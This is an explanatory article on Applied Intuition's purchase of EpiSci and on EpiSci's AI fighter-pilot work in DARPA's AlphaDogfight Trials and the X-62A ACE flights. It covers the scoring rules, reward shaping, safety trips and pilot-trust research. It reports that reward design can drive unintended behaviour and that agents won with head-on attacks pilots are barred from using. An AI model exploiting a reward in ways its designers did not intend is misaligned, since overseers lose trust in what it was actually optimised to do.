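# Applied Intuition's purchase of EpiSci and its AI fighter-pilot software

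## EpiSci and the two deals to buy it

EpiSys Science, Inc., or EpiSci, is a small company in Poway, California. Its software pilots military aircraft, drones and uncrewed boats, and has flown an F-16 test aircraft in mock dogfights. On 6 February 2025 Applied Intuition, a company in Mountain View, California, that makes simulation and autonomy software for vehicles, announced that it had bought EpiSci. Under the terms that Applied Intuition (2025) published, EpiSci became a wholly owned subsidiary, and its co-founders, Bo Ryu and Tamal Bose, joined Applied with all their staff. Applied did not disclose the price.

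Applied's deal was the second to buy EpiSci in eight months. In June 2024 EpiSci had agreed to sell itself to Merlin, a Boston firm that develops automated flight, but that deal fell through. Some company profiles wrongly date Applied's purchase to June 2024, the month of the Merlin agreement.

### Flying the aircraft and deciding what it should do

The word "autonomy" covers several jobs in a military aircraft. Mission autonomy is the software that decides what the aircraft should do. If an uncrewed jet on patrol picks up an unknown aircraft on radar 80 kilometres away, this software decides whether to investigate, from which side to approach, and when low fuel should end the chase. Flight autonomy is the software that flies the jet safely. If the order is to climb to 9,000 metres and turn north-east, it works the throttle and control surfaces, and keeps the jet from stalling or hitting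 the ground.

Once the two aircraft start to fight, orders of that kind come too slowly, and a pilot has to choose each turn, climb or roll from moment to moment. An AI pilot, or agent, is software that does this in a simulator or in the air. EpiSci calls its software tactical autonomy and sells it as TacticalAI. The label has expanded from dogfighting to coordinating several drones or boats on one task.

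Engineers can write an AI pilot's rules by hand or have the software learn them, usually through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The software flies a very large number of simulated fights. It gains reward for getting behind its opponent, for example, and loses reward for crashing, and it gradually comes to favour the actions that have earned the most. What it has to learn depends on the distance to its opponent. Combat within visual range, where pilots can see each other, is a dogfight in which manoeuvre decides much of the outcome, while combat beyond visual range depends on sensors and missiles.

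### Research contracts and a first licence

Ryu and Bose founded EpiSci in 2012, and ten years later it still relied mainly on government research money. In March 2022 it had a little over 30 employees and more than ten customers, according to *Capabilities for HAYSTAC* (Ryu, 2022), a slide presentation for IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its orders to date totaled more than $32 million. More than 30 projects had come through two federal schemes that reserve research money for small firms. Projects in these schemes move from a feasibility study to a prototype and then to a sale funded from another budget. EpiSci had eight projects at the prototype phase and one at the sale phase.

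Ryu listed EpiSci's non-research income separately, and it was small. A licence for "virtual pilots" brought in more than $1 million a year, and a product for drone swarms, SwarmSense.ai, had earned a little over $800,000 by December 2021. The company's orders averaged about $3 million a year over ten years, so the licence was a significant second source of income, but far too little to cover 30 salaries. The same slide lists a $46 billion contract at Eglin Air Force Base. That figure is the ceiling on a purchasing arrangement under which many firms compete for orders, not EpiSci's income.

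The licence came from work with Red 6, a company that makes augmented-reality headsets for pilots in flight. Air forces pay a lot for real aircraft to play the enemy in training, and Red 6 wanted to show pilots a virtual enemy in their visors instead. The War Zone's *Pilot In A Real Aircraft Just Fought An AI-Driven Virtual Enemy Jet* describes a 2020 test in which Red 6's chief executive, Daniel Robinson, took off from Camarillo Airport in California in a Berkut 540, a light experimental aircraft. EpiSci's software flew the opponent, a simulated Chinese J-20 stealth fighter that appeared in Robinson's display and reacted to what the Berkut did. The two companies called it the first dogfight between a real aircraft and an AI-driven virtual one.

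According to The Batch's *Phantom Menace*, EpiSci built the opponent by combining reinforcement learning with hand-written rules and deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Chris Gentile, then EpiSci's vice president for tactical autonomous systems, told The Batch that the flight had shown that the agent, which had previously run on computers on the ground, could run on the hardware aboard a small aircraft, taking its input from satellite positioning and inertial sensors. He said it had also shown that EpiSci could limit how the agent fought. Because a beginner learns little from an opponent that wins every time, the company restricted the agent to behaviour useful for teaching but left it free to react to the pilot's mistakes.

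Gentile saw the market in training, where the product was ready, and said software that controlled real fighters might come later. Red 6 then won an Air Force contract worth up to $70 million over five years, as The War Zone's *Augmented Reality Dogfight Training For Fighter Pilots Has Made A Major Leap* reported in 2021. The contract was Red 6's, and EpiSci's share of the business was the licence.

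Top Aces, which hires out its own F-16s to play the enemy in training exercises for US Air Force pilots, bought a stake in EpiSci in March 2023 for an undisclosed sum. It planned to put AI tools into those F-16s through its own mission system, which was designed to accept other companies' software (Top Aces, 2023). Ryu thought a pilot's trust in AI would be critical in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force programme for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters.

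### Dogfights, drones, boats and missiles

EpiSci did its best-known work for DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds early military research. In August 2020 EpiSci competed in the agency's AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest between AI pilots. That November DARPA (2020) picked it as one of five developers for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that used dogfighting to study how far pilots can trust AI. The others were Boeing, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI. ACE later put EpiSci's agent aboard the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that AI pilots can fly with a safety pilot in the cockpit.

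The company's other work was varied for a firm of its size. In 2021 it won a Navy prize challenge on flying drones through buildings, against more than 20 other entrants by Ryu's count, after moving its software from simulation to real drones in under three months. Ryu also claimed first place in the Air Force's Golden Horde project, which concerned weapons that share data and coordinate in flight. Both results come from slides in which Ryu was pitching a different project, a simulator of human movement that would predict when a person was about to leave a normal route.

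Two of these lines of work grew. EpiSci tested teams of drones under the Air Force's Autonomy Prime programme. Defense Daily reported that operators there trained on a system called Starling. At sea, EpiSci worked for the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific on Project Overwatch, an effort to develop mission autonomy that does not depend on the type of vehicle. The centre renewed that contract in June 2024. Ryu told Aviation Today at the time that EpiSci's software had run on 12 types of uncrewed aircraft and vessel in the previous six months. The company was also helping the Space Development Agency, which builds military satellite networks, to track hypersonic missiles.

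Meanwhile, fighter work was moving to longer-range combat. In the same week of June 2024, EpiSci and PhysicsAI announced an 18-month, $6 million contract under DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme. Inside Defense described the task as developing software for teams of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. The plan was to develop it on F-16s with a human supervising and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft.

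Sources put EpiSci's award from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, at either $15 million or $12.434 million. In June 2024 the company announced $15 million in matching funds, which depend on money from other sources as well. HigherGov's *FA228025C0002*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, lists a contract that started on 13 December 2024 and could pay up to $15.0 million. The Air Force committed $12.434 million at signing, the figure in the official notice that Defense Daily carried, and had not committed the remaining $2.566 million by January 2026. The money was for a "modular autonomy kit", software that EpiSci could adapt to different aircraft and missions. EpiSci was the only bidder.

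### The Merlin agreement

By then, an earlier deal for Merlin to buy EpiSci had fallen through. The two companies announced on 13 June 2024 that they had agreed terms for a "future acquisition". They did not disclose the terms, and they expected to close within 90 days, by mid-September. EpiSci had about 60 employees, roughly twice as many as two years earlier, and Merlin had about 130. Ryu was to keep running EpiSci.

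The deal would combine Merlin's flight autonomy with EpiSci's combat tactics. Merlin's chief executive, Matt George, told Aviation Today that his company worked on "98 percent of flying", meaning keeping the aircraft in the air, navigating and talking to air traffic control. Its customers flew transports and tankers. It was working with the Air Force on the KC-135 tanker, and that same week it won a $105 million contract from US Special Operations Command to reduce the crew's workload on the C-130J transport. EpiSci would add dogfighting and swarming, so a customer could buy both kinds of autonomy from one supplier. George said that no other company had that combination, but his claim is hard to judge because Shield AI, a competitor, had also flown its own AI pilot on the X-62A.

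George also wanted to use the combined software in commercial aircraft. He wanted to draw on data from flights by human pilots, because automation copes badly with events nobody planned for. Ryu's reason for selling was that joining Merlin would get TacticalAI to customers much faster.

Some time between that summer and Applied's announcement the next February, Merlin said the deal was off and gave no reason. Defense Daily's *Merlin, EpiSci Deal Falls Through* quoted George as saying that the combination had "initially seemed" able to strengthen Merlin's position. His wording suggests that Merlin had come to doubt the fit, but it does not rule out a dispute over price, a financing problem or second thoughts at EpiSci. In March 2026 Merlin joined the Nasdaq by merging with a listed shell company. The merger raised about $200 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that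 advised on it.

### What Applied Intuition was buying

Applied came from the car industry. It started in 2017, and by early 2025 it counted 18 of the world's 20 largest carmakers as customers for its tools for building and testing driver-assistance and self-driving software. Its defence business grew out of the same tools. In 2022 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Applied to provide a platform for developing and testing software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle. In January 2025, a month before the EpiSci purchase, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Applied a production contract worth up to $171 million for its development and testing platform.

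Almost none of this work was in the air. Applied's chief executive, Qasar Younis, told Courtney Albon of the defence outlet C4ISRNET that the company had done a lot of autonomy on land and wanted to extend its range to air, sea and space. EpiSci had run its software in the air and at sea, and had satellite work too. It also had a record of flights in a real fighter with Air Force pilots aboard, which spending on simulators could not quickly produce.

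EpiSci's needs are less well documented, but its accounts give a strong hint. It had won dozens of research contracts but had very few products in regular sale. Applied had just signed a production contract with a ceiling more than five times the value of all EpiSci's orders in its first ten years. In February 2025, Ryu said the sale would speed up the delivery of EpiSci's software to the armed forces, which was close to the explanation he had given for the Merlin deal.

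Applied's technology also fitted EpiSci's in a more specific way than Merlin's had. An AI pilot that learns by trial and error does most of its learning in simulation, and simulation was Applied's business. Applied Intuition's *Securing Land, Air, Sea, and Space* (2025) argues that better simulators would make testing faster and raise confidence in tactics that can't be tried in the open because a rival might be watching. The argument is sound, but EpiSci had been training agents in simulators since at least 2020, so Applied was offering better tools for something EpiSci already did. Merlin would have added the routine flying of large aircraft, which EpiSci's own software largely left out.

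Applied has given different reasons for the purchase in public. Its article on the day of the purchase presented the deal as a way to strengthen US and allied forces, in contrast to acquisitions that are "about securing new markets". Jason Brown, who ran Applied's defence business, talked to Albon mostly about the market. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones, was driving up demand for autonomy software, and Brown expected further business in fitting such software to vehicles and aircraft already in service. "This is a big market that is about to explode", he said. Brown's reasons are more concrete and better explain the timing.

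None of these statements helps establish the price. Investors valued Applied at $6 billion in its most recent fundraising, but that figure can't be used to estimate what Applied paid for EpiSci, a firm of about 60 people.

### Javorsek's move from DARPA to EpiSci

EpiSci's president at the time of the sale was Dan Javorsek, a retired Air Force colonel and test pilot with the call sign "Animal". He had been DARPA's programme manager for ACE when the agency gave EpiSci its contract in November 2020. In the announcement, he said DARPA would evaluate how well each of the five developers, including EpiSci, improved its algorithms.

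Javorsek held another Air Force post between managing ACE at DARPA and joining EpiSci. AFOTEC's *Colonel Dan Javorsek* (2022), an official biography from the Air Force's operational test centre, lists him at DARPA from July 2018 to March 2021. In April 2021 he took command of the centre's Detachment 6 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which tests fighter aircraft in realistic conditions. Engage's *Dan Javorsek*, a speakers' bureau profile, describes him joining EpiSci after a 24-year career, at first as chief technology officer. He was commissioned in 1999, so he would have left the Air Force in about 2023, about two years after he stopped managing ACE and while the programme was still running.

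That sequence shows how small this field is, but it does not show that Javorsek favoured EpiSci in 2020, when it was one of five winners. US law limits what former officials may do for companies whose contracts they handled, but the limits depend on the official's exact role in the contract and the duties of the new job, and the dates show neither. Chris Cotting also moved from government to EpiSci, and later returned. He led the Air Force Test Pilot School's side of ACE, became EpiSci's vice president of engineering and head of test, and joined DARPA as a programme manager in February 2026, according to DARPA's *Chris "Doc" Cotting*.

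Javorsek did not stay long either. He became chief engineer at Applied after the sale, and on 27 May 2026 Scientific Systems (2026), a Massachusetts autonomy company founded in 1990, named him its chief strategy officer. Louis Dube joined Scientific Systems at the same time. He had been EpiSci's vice president of air combat autonomy, as ExecutiveBiz's *Scientific Systems Names Dan Javorsek Chief Strategy Officer, Adds 2 Growth Executives* reported, and had worked there on software for the larger classes of military drone. Within 16 months of the purchase, Applied had lost EpiSci's former president, its head of test and the executive in charge of air combat.

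## The AlphaDogfight Trials: AI pilots in simulation

Between November 2019 and August 2020, eight teams, including EpiSci, built AI pilots for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated dogfights. EpiSci was eliminated before the last day of the finals. Heron Systems, a Maryland company with about 30 employees, beat the other teams and then won 5–0 against a human F-16 pilot.

The AlphaDogfight Trials offered no prize money. DARPA (2019) wanted the contest to widen the pool of AI developers before it invited bids for Air Combat Evolution, and it chose teams ranging from small firms to Lockheed Martin.

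### What counted as a win

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the contest, built its simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. Teams flew a simulated F-15 in the first trial. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020), the organisers switched to the F-16 for the second, partly to show that the approach would work on another aircraft.

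*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry and includes the scoring rules. Co-author Dan Javorsek managed the contest for DARPA and later became EpiSci's chief technology officer.

An agent could read its own aircraft's position, speed, acceleration, attitude, fuel, thrust and the angle at which air met the wings 50 times per simulated second. It also received the opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor errors. It then set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, the same four controls that a pilot has.

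The only weapon was a gun, and the simulator did not model bullets. An agent scored whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the agent's nose. In practice the nose had to point within one degree of the target. For as long as that lasted, the opponent lost health at a rate that depended on the distance *d* in feet:

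damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

Each aircraft started with a health of 1.0, according to an earlier version of the Lockheed paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021). A shot from 2,000 feet therefore took 0.4 of the opponent's health per second, and a shot from 500 feet took all of it in one second. The gun did no damage from closer than 500 feet. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero or the opponent dropped below 1,000 feet of altitude. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

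Suppose one jet, Blue, starts 2,500 feet behind another, Red, at the same speed and with its nose pointed at Red. The damage rate is (3,000 − 2,500) / 2,500, or 0.2 per second, so after one second Red has 0.8 left. Blue takes no damage because Red's nose points away from it.

Red now turns hard. Blue closes to 2,000 feet, where a well-aimed shot would do 0.4 damage per second, but Blue's nose is three degrees off target, so it does no damage.

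Both jets then turn and meet head-on. From 3,000 feet apart, each keeps its nose on the other as they close at 1,000 feet per second, or about 300 knots each. After *t* seconds the damage rate is 0.4*t*, so each has taken 0.2*t*² in total. After two seconds they are 1,000 feet apart and each has lost 0.8. Red is at zero, and Blue wins with 0.2 left.

An agent behind its opponent is safe, but it scores slowly at long range. A head-on pass can end the fight in little more than two seconds and puts both aircraft at equal risk, so it favors the agent that aims better or holds its aim longer.

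### How software learns to dogfight

EpiSci has published very little about how its entry worked or the design it later sold as TacticalAI. EpiSci (2022) called its systems "trustable, modular, and explainable" in its slides. Defense Daily reported the company's claim that TacticalAI was "hardware agnostic", meaning it could run on different kinds of vehicle. Neither description explains how the software chooses a turn. The virtual J-20 that EpiSci built for Red 6 combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules, and the contest entry may have done the same, but that is a guess.

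Lockheed published its method in detail, so its agent can illustrate how such training works, although EpiSci's method may have been quite different. At each step, the agent's neural network receives the observations and outputs settings for the four controls. The simulator advances the fight by a fiftieth of a second and returns new observations and a reward, which may be negative. The training software stores this experience and uses it to adjust the network.

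Lockheed used an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of network together. The actor chooses the controls, and the critic estimates how much reward each choice will bring over the rest of the fight. Training corrects the critic's estimates against the actual rewards and shifts the actor towards choices the critic rates highly. The algorithm also gives the actor a bonus for varying its choices, because an agent that settles too early on one manoeuvre may never find a better one.

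An untrained agent almost never gets its nose within one degree of a moving jet, so it might learn nothing if damage were the only source of reward. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps, with advice from fighter pilots. One gave the agent about +1 for sitting directly behind its opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 when their positions were reversed. A penalty for flying low rose from almost nothing at 1,400 feet to nearly 4 at 1,200 feet, well before the agent reached the floor.

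These extra rewards also build the designers' opinions into the agent. Under Lockheed's formula for position, meeting an opponent head-on earned −1, as bad as being chased, even if the agent's own nose was on target. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, APL's account of the contest, that extra rewards can encourage unintended behaviour and keep an agent from finding the best tactics.

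Lockheed trained three separate networks with different rewards. One was rewarded for getting behind the opponent and staying there. The other two had no reward for position and learned to shoot from any direction. Of these, one was rewarded more for close, damaging shots and the other equally for shots at all distances. A fourth network chose ten times per second which of the three should fly. In tests, the combined system did at least as well against each opponent as the best of the three did alone.

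An agent also needs opponents of the right difficulty. Lockheed's agent first trained against easy, scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than it lost, the engineers added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent, and the training software more often picked the opponents that gave it the most trouble. The agent faced about 30 opponents in all, not counting its current self. Some of the networks trained for up to a month on a rented machine that ran 21 copies of the simulator at once.

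APL also built practice opponents for the teams. The simplest flew straight and level, and a better one recognised a few situations and gave a scripted response to each. If an enemy closed in from behind, for example, it could brake sharply to make the enemy overshoot. APL's most advanced agent learned by self-play, fighting a library of its own earlier versions. When it beat them often enough, APL added a copy of it to the library and training continued against the stronger set.

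### EpiSci's place and Heron's win

In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought only APL's agents. They first fought each other in May 2020, in a practice round that the organisers added when the pandemic delayed the finals. The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August. On the first day, all eight teams faced five APL opponents. According to *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020), these ranged from a "zombie" that flew like a cruise missile to simulated fighters. On the second day, every team fought every other in matches of up to 20 fights. The best four teams over the two days advanced to a knockout round.

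DeMay and colleagues list EpiSci, Georgia Tech, Perspecta Labs and SoarTech as eliminated before the third day, but give no scores for the four. Georgia Tech's research institute, GTRI (2020), reported that its own entry finished sixth, so EpiSci finished fifth, seventh or eighth.

In the semi-finals, Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed in the final by 16 to 4. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate head-on gun attacks.

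Lockheed's engineers found a more specific reason for their defeat. Their agent hit Heron's slightly more often, but from farther away, so each hit did less damage. Within 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept shooting. Most fights ended in that first exchange, which Heron's agent barely survived.

By the damage formula, if two undamaged jets meet head-on at the closing speed in the example above and both aim perfectly, each has about 3% of its health left at 800 feet. An agent that breaks off there spares an opponent it could have destroyed with another 0.04 seconds of fire. Pope and colleagues suspect that their training taught the agent this habit. To give it more practice at shooting, they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten, and they had never shown it how much health the opponent had left. When the agent survived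 the first pass, it usually gained the better position.

Heron's last opponent was "Banger", an F-16 pilot from the District of Columbia Air National Guard who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He flew wearing a virtual-reality headset and lost all five fights, most of them in the first head-on pass. In the fifth, he survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply up and down as well as sideways.

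Five fights against one man are a small sample, but the earlier version of Lockheed's paper describes its agent as one of four that beat the Air Force pilot 5–0. If all four did, Heron's result was not luck, and several different designs could beat an expert human under these rules.

### How much the result proved

The rules gave software large advantages that it would not have in a real aircraft. An agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, while a real pilot has to keep the enemy in sight or find it with sensors. APL tried to reduce this advantage by giving Banger a marker that pointed to his opponent when it was out of view, but he still had to look at the marker, interpret it and react. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that "perfect state information" was unrealistic.

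Head-on gun attacks are a more serious problem because they decided most of the fights. Air Force training rules forbid them because of the collision risk, and GTRI noted that fighter pilots do not typically use them. Banger was flying much as he had been taught, against an opponent that had learned only what the simulator rewarded. A jet with 3% of its health left also counted as a clean winner. A real pilot would be very unlikely to trade fire at that risk, and Lockheed's engineers argued that their more cautious agent might make a better wingman where self-preservation mattered.

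The agents could also be fragile to tiny numerical differences. Lockheed's team found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. These differences built up over thousands of control decisions and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers solved the problem by cutting the numbers to fewer decimal places during training. Real sensors and air would introduce much larger differences.

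During the contest's broadcast, DARPA officials said the technology still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls (Breaking Defense, 2020). In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek described the aim as earning fighter pilots' respect, and said the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment". He accepted that dogfights were becoming less likely, but saw them as a step towards harder missions, such as attacking air defences, in which a human would direct several aircraft while software handled the manoeuvres.

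That is a fair answer to the complaint that dogfighting is outdated. It is less convincing about trust, because pilots had watched an AI win with shots they are not allowed to practise. Javorsek himself told Aviation Today (2020) that pilots were split, and that younger pilots were less reluctant to accept such systems.

The contest helped DARPA find developers. Four of the five it picked for Air Combat Evolution that November had competed in the trials. EpiSci was picked despite finishing outside the top four. Lockheed, the runner-up, was not, though it may not have bid. The programme later had AI pilots fly a real F-16 against one flown by a human, according to DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024).

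## Air Combat Evolution: AI pilots in a real F-16

DARPA started Air Combat Evolution in 2019 to find out how far a pilot can trust software to fly the aircraft in a fight. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) reported that military leaders expected fighter pilots to fly alongside increasingly capable drones and to work more like team captains than traditional pilots. A pilot who has to watch every turn each drone makes has little attention left for the battle. DARPA chose dogfighting as the test because it is one of the hardest jobs to hand over to software. From December 2022, AI pilots from EpiSci and other developers flew the X-62A VISTA.

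### How ACE measured trust

ACE's researchers wanted pilots' trust in the software to match what it could do. A pilot who trusts it too little keeps checking it or takes back the controls, which defeats the purpose of having it fly, while one who trusts it too much may miss a dangerous mistake. SoarTech, another of the 2020 contestants, led the first phase of this work. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, it modelled pilots' trust from physiological data and from how they interacted with the software, and planned to compare that trust with the software's actual abilities.

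Air Force test pilots made many of the trust flights in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers at the University of Iowa. Sensors in the cockpit recorded their physical responses, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with nine pilots and nine short combat scenarios in live flight. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot worked on a mission-management task and monitored the agent. The researchers recorded when pilots switched the agent off, how much they looked across to check on it, and how hard they were working mentally. They compared these measures with conventional, subjective ratings of trust.

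The measures show how much a pilot trusts the software, but not whether the software deserves that trust. A pilot who never looks up counts as trusting even if the aircraft is heading for the ground. Highland and colleagues left it to later work to separate appropriate trust from too much or too little.

A later experiment, which ACE partly funded, has a related weakness because the experimenters only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between watching the autonomy and doing other tasks. With the system on, pilots reported more trust, did better at their tasks and had a lower mental workload. The result is good evidence about cockpit design, but it also shows that a better display can raise trust without any improvement in the software.

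### How an agent's commands reached the controls

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft before trying a full-sized jet. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, said the X-62A let the programme skip that phase and save a year or more.

The Test Pilot School had long used the X-62A to imitate other aircraft. Engineers can program it to respond to its controls like another type, such as the MQ-20 drone. After two years of modifications, it flew with updated software on 20 September 2022, according to *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* by Calspan, the aerospace testing company that supplied the updated simulation system. Mönch's *First Engagement of AI on a Tactical Aircraft* lists two additions from Lockheed Martin: the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, which lets software command the jet, and the Model Following Algorithm, which makes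 the jet respond like the aircraft it is imitating.

APL, the laboratory that had run the 2020 contest, wrote ADOM, the software that connected each developer's agent to these systems. "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A," said Mike Avera of Johns Hopkins APL. Because the agents all connected through the same software, engineers could replace one company's agent with another's in minutes. APL's engineers also added simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols, and set up the communication links that let the pilots and the ground team follow the test.

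The jet's main protection was a system of "safety trips". The Air Current reports that the system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits on how the aircraft is flying. If an agent flies the jet too close to a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The safety pilot can also disconnect the agent at any time.

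Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be unnerving because things still seem to be going wrong for a moment before they improve. The team left the system unchanged during the upgrade because they were about to hand the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". Gray said every test was considered low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

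The Air Force could therefore fly an agent without first proving it safe. Engineers could study the data from a flight, revise the agent and fly it again within hours. The flights prove less about an uncrewed fighter, which would have no safety pilot to take over. Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, partly because the software's reasoning can be hard to inspect.

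### Why simulated skill can fail in the air

An agent learns to control the simulated aircraft, including any ways it differs from the real one. If the real jet takes a tenth of a second longer than the simulated one to stop rolling, then at 200 degrees per second it rolls 20 degrees too far. The agent corrects, overshoots the other way, and may rock from side to side when it should be aiming. Wind, fuel load and small computer delays can cause such differences.

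Hefron said the first X-62A flights had shown "some differences" from the simulations but no major problems. DARPA did not publish the size of those differences, so outsiders can't tell how well the agents' skills carried over to real flight.

Experiments with a small interceptor aircraft show how hard such failures can be to diagnose. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a controller in simulation and then tested it against a real moving aircraft. The interceptor struggled to keep the target in its camera's view, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller flew badly outside the simulator or the vision system was failing to detect the target. To test the controller without vision, they gave it a stationary virtual target. In the first successful tests, the interceptor flew through the target on five of six attempts.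 Since the controller could fly well enough, perception was the likelier problem.

Like the 2020 contest, the X-62A flights did not test the agents' perception. Valpiani, who later moved to DARPA, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, adds that the X-62A did not face uncooperative adversaries or contested environments, where an enemy may, for example, jam signals. The flights provided good evidence that an agent could handle a real jet, but little evidence about whether it could find and fight an enemy trying to hide. DARPA began tests on F-16s with ordinary sensors in July 2026.

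### The flights, from December 2022 to May 2024

AI pilots first flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights, and Mönch reported more than 17 hours under AI control. ACE shared the flights with the laboratory's programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and ACE's agents dogfought against simulated AI pilots. Both sets of agents had to stay inside the real boundaries of the test airspace. Because the opponents were simulated, the flights tested how an agent handled a real aircraft without endangering a second crew.

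A second aircraft joined the tests in September 2023. Over a couple of weeks, AI pilots in the X-62A fought a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. DARPA called these the first such tests in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose attacks. The two jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from collision.

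Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic safety trips activated. A DARPA video claimed that the X-62A had never broken human norms for safe flight.

Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the win and loss record, citing national security. Hefron argued that who won did not capture what the team had tested, and Valpiani said the agents had "performed well in general". Hefron's argument is reasonable for a safety programme, since an agent can lose a fight and still fly safely. But without the record, nobody outside the programme can compare these agents with a human pilot, or claim that they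 are superior in real aircraft, as was claimed after the 5–0 result in simulation.

ACE's original question was also still partly unanswered. Hefron said the programme had yet to demonstrate a human and an AI pilot fighting together, the situation that had made trust important.

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A with a safety pilot behind him. Neither touched the controls during the test flight, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. The jet flew a series of separate dogfighting exercises, in which the agents responded to a "simulated threat". Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes the X-62A chasing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The two accounts are compatible if the crewed jet acted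 as the simulated threat, or if the opponent changed between exercises.

Kendall's presence showed how confident the Air Force was in the aircraft and its safeguards. His flight added less as a technical test, because AI pilots had flown against a crewed F-16 eight months earlier.

### Which flights EpiSci can take credit for

EpiSci was an ACE contractor. DARPA announced its selection in 2020, and Kohler reports that the Air Force's list of industry partners includes EpiSci, Calspan, Cubic, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and Shield AI. Johns Hopkins APL gives the same list with PhysicsAI added. The companies listed did not necessarily all have agents that flew. Calspan, for example, worked on the aircraft itself.

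There is separate and equally good evidence that EpiSci's agent flew the X-62A. DARPA said that EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew different algorithms on the jet in December 2022. DARPA was paying for the work and had no obvious reason to credit a company whose software had not flown.

Connecting EpiSci with a particular dogfight is much harder. Neither Kohler nor Breaking Defense identifies the developer behind any of the September 2023 engagements, and Hatch and Kozaitis don't credit any company with Kendall's flight. Defense Daily's *Applied Intuition Acquires EpiSci, Creating Multi-Domain Autonomy Solutions Company* describes EpiSci as one of several companies whose software flew the jet with Kendall aboard. APL says its own algorithms commanded the X-62A in the lead-up to that flight. EpiSci's software therefore probably flew part of Kendall's sortie, but crediting EpiSci with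 the whole flight would be wrong.

EpiSci has also claimed, according to Aviation Today, that its software "demonstrated the longest single engagement" on Kendall's flight and flew the only unscripted engagement at high aspect, meaning with the aircraft facing each other. EpiSci is the only source for both claims. They may be true, but a long engagement is not necessarily a good one, because a dogfight can last a long time when neither side is able to finish it. The X-62A had already flown nose-to-nose engagements in 2023, so "only" makes most sense as a comparison with the other software on Kendall's flight.

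EpiSci also said that fighter pilots had assessed its agents as the "most trustable" for combat within visual range. It presented this assessment as additional to its live flights. Ryu had made almost the same claim in March 2022, in a slide that described EpiSci's agents as "rated the most trustworthy by human pilots". That was nine months before any AI pilot flew the X-62A, so at least the earlier rating must have come from somewhere else, most likely simulators. Such a rating would be the most valuable result EpiSci could have in a programme about trust, but it also rests on the company's word. EpiSci did not give the scores, the number of pilots or the agents they compared.

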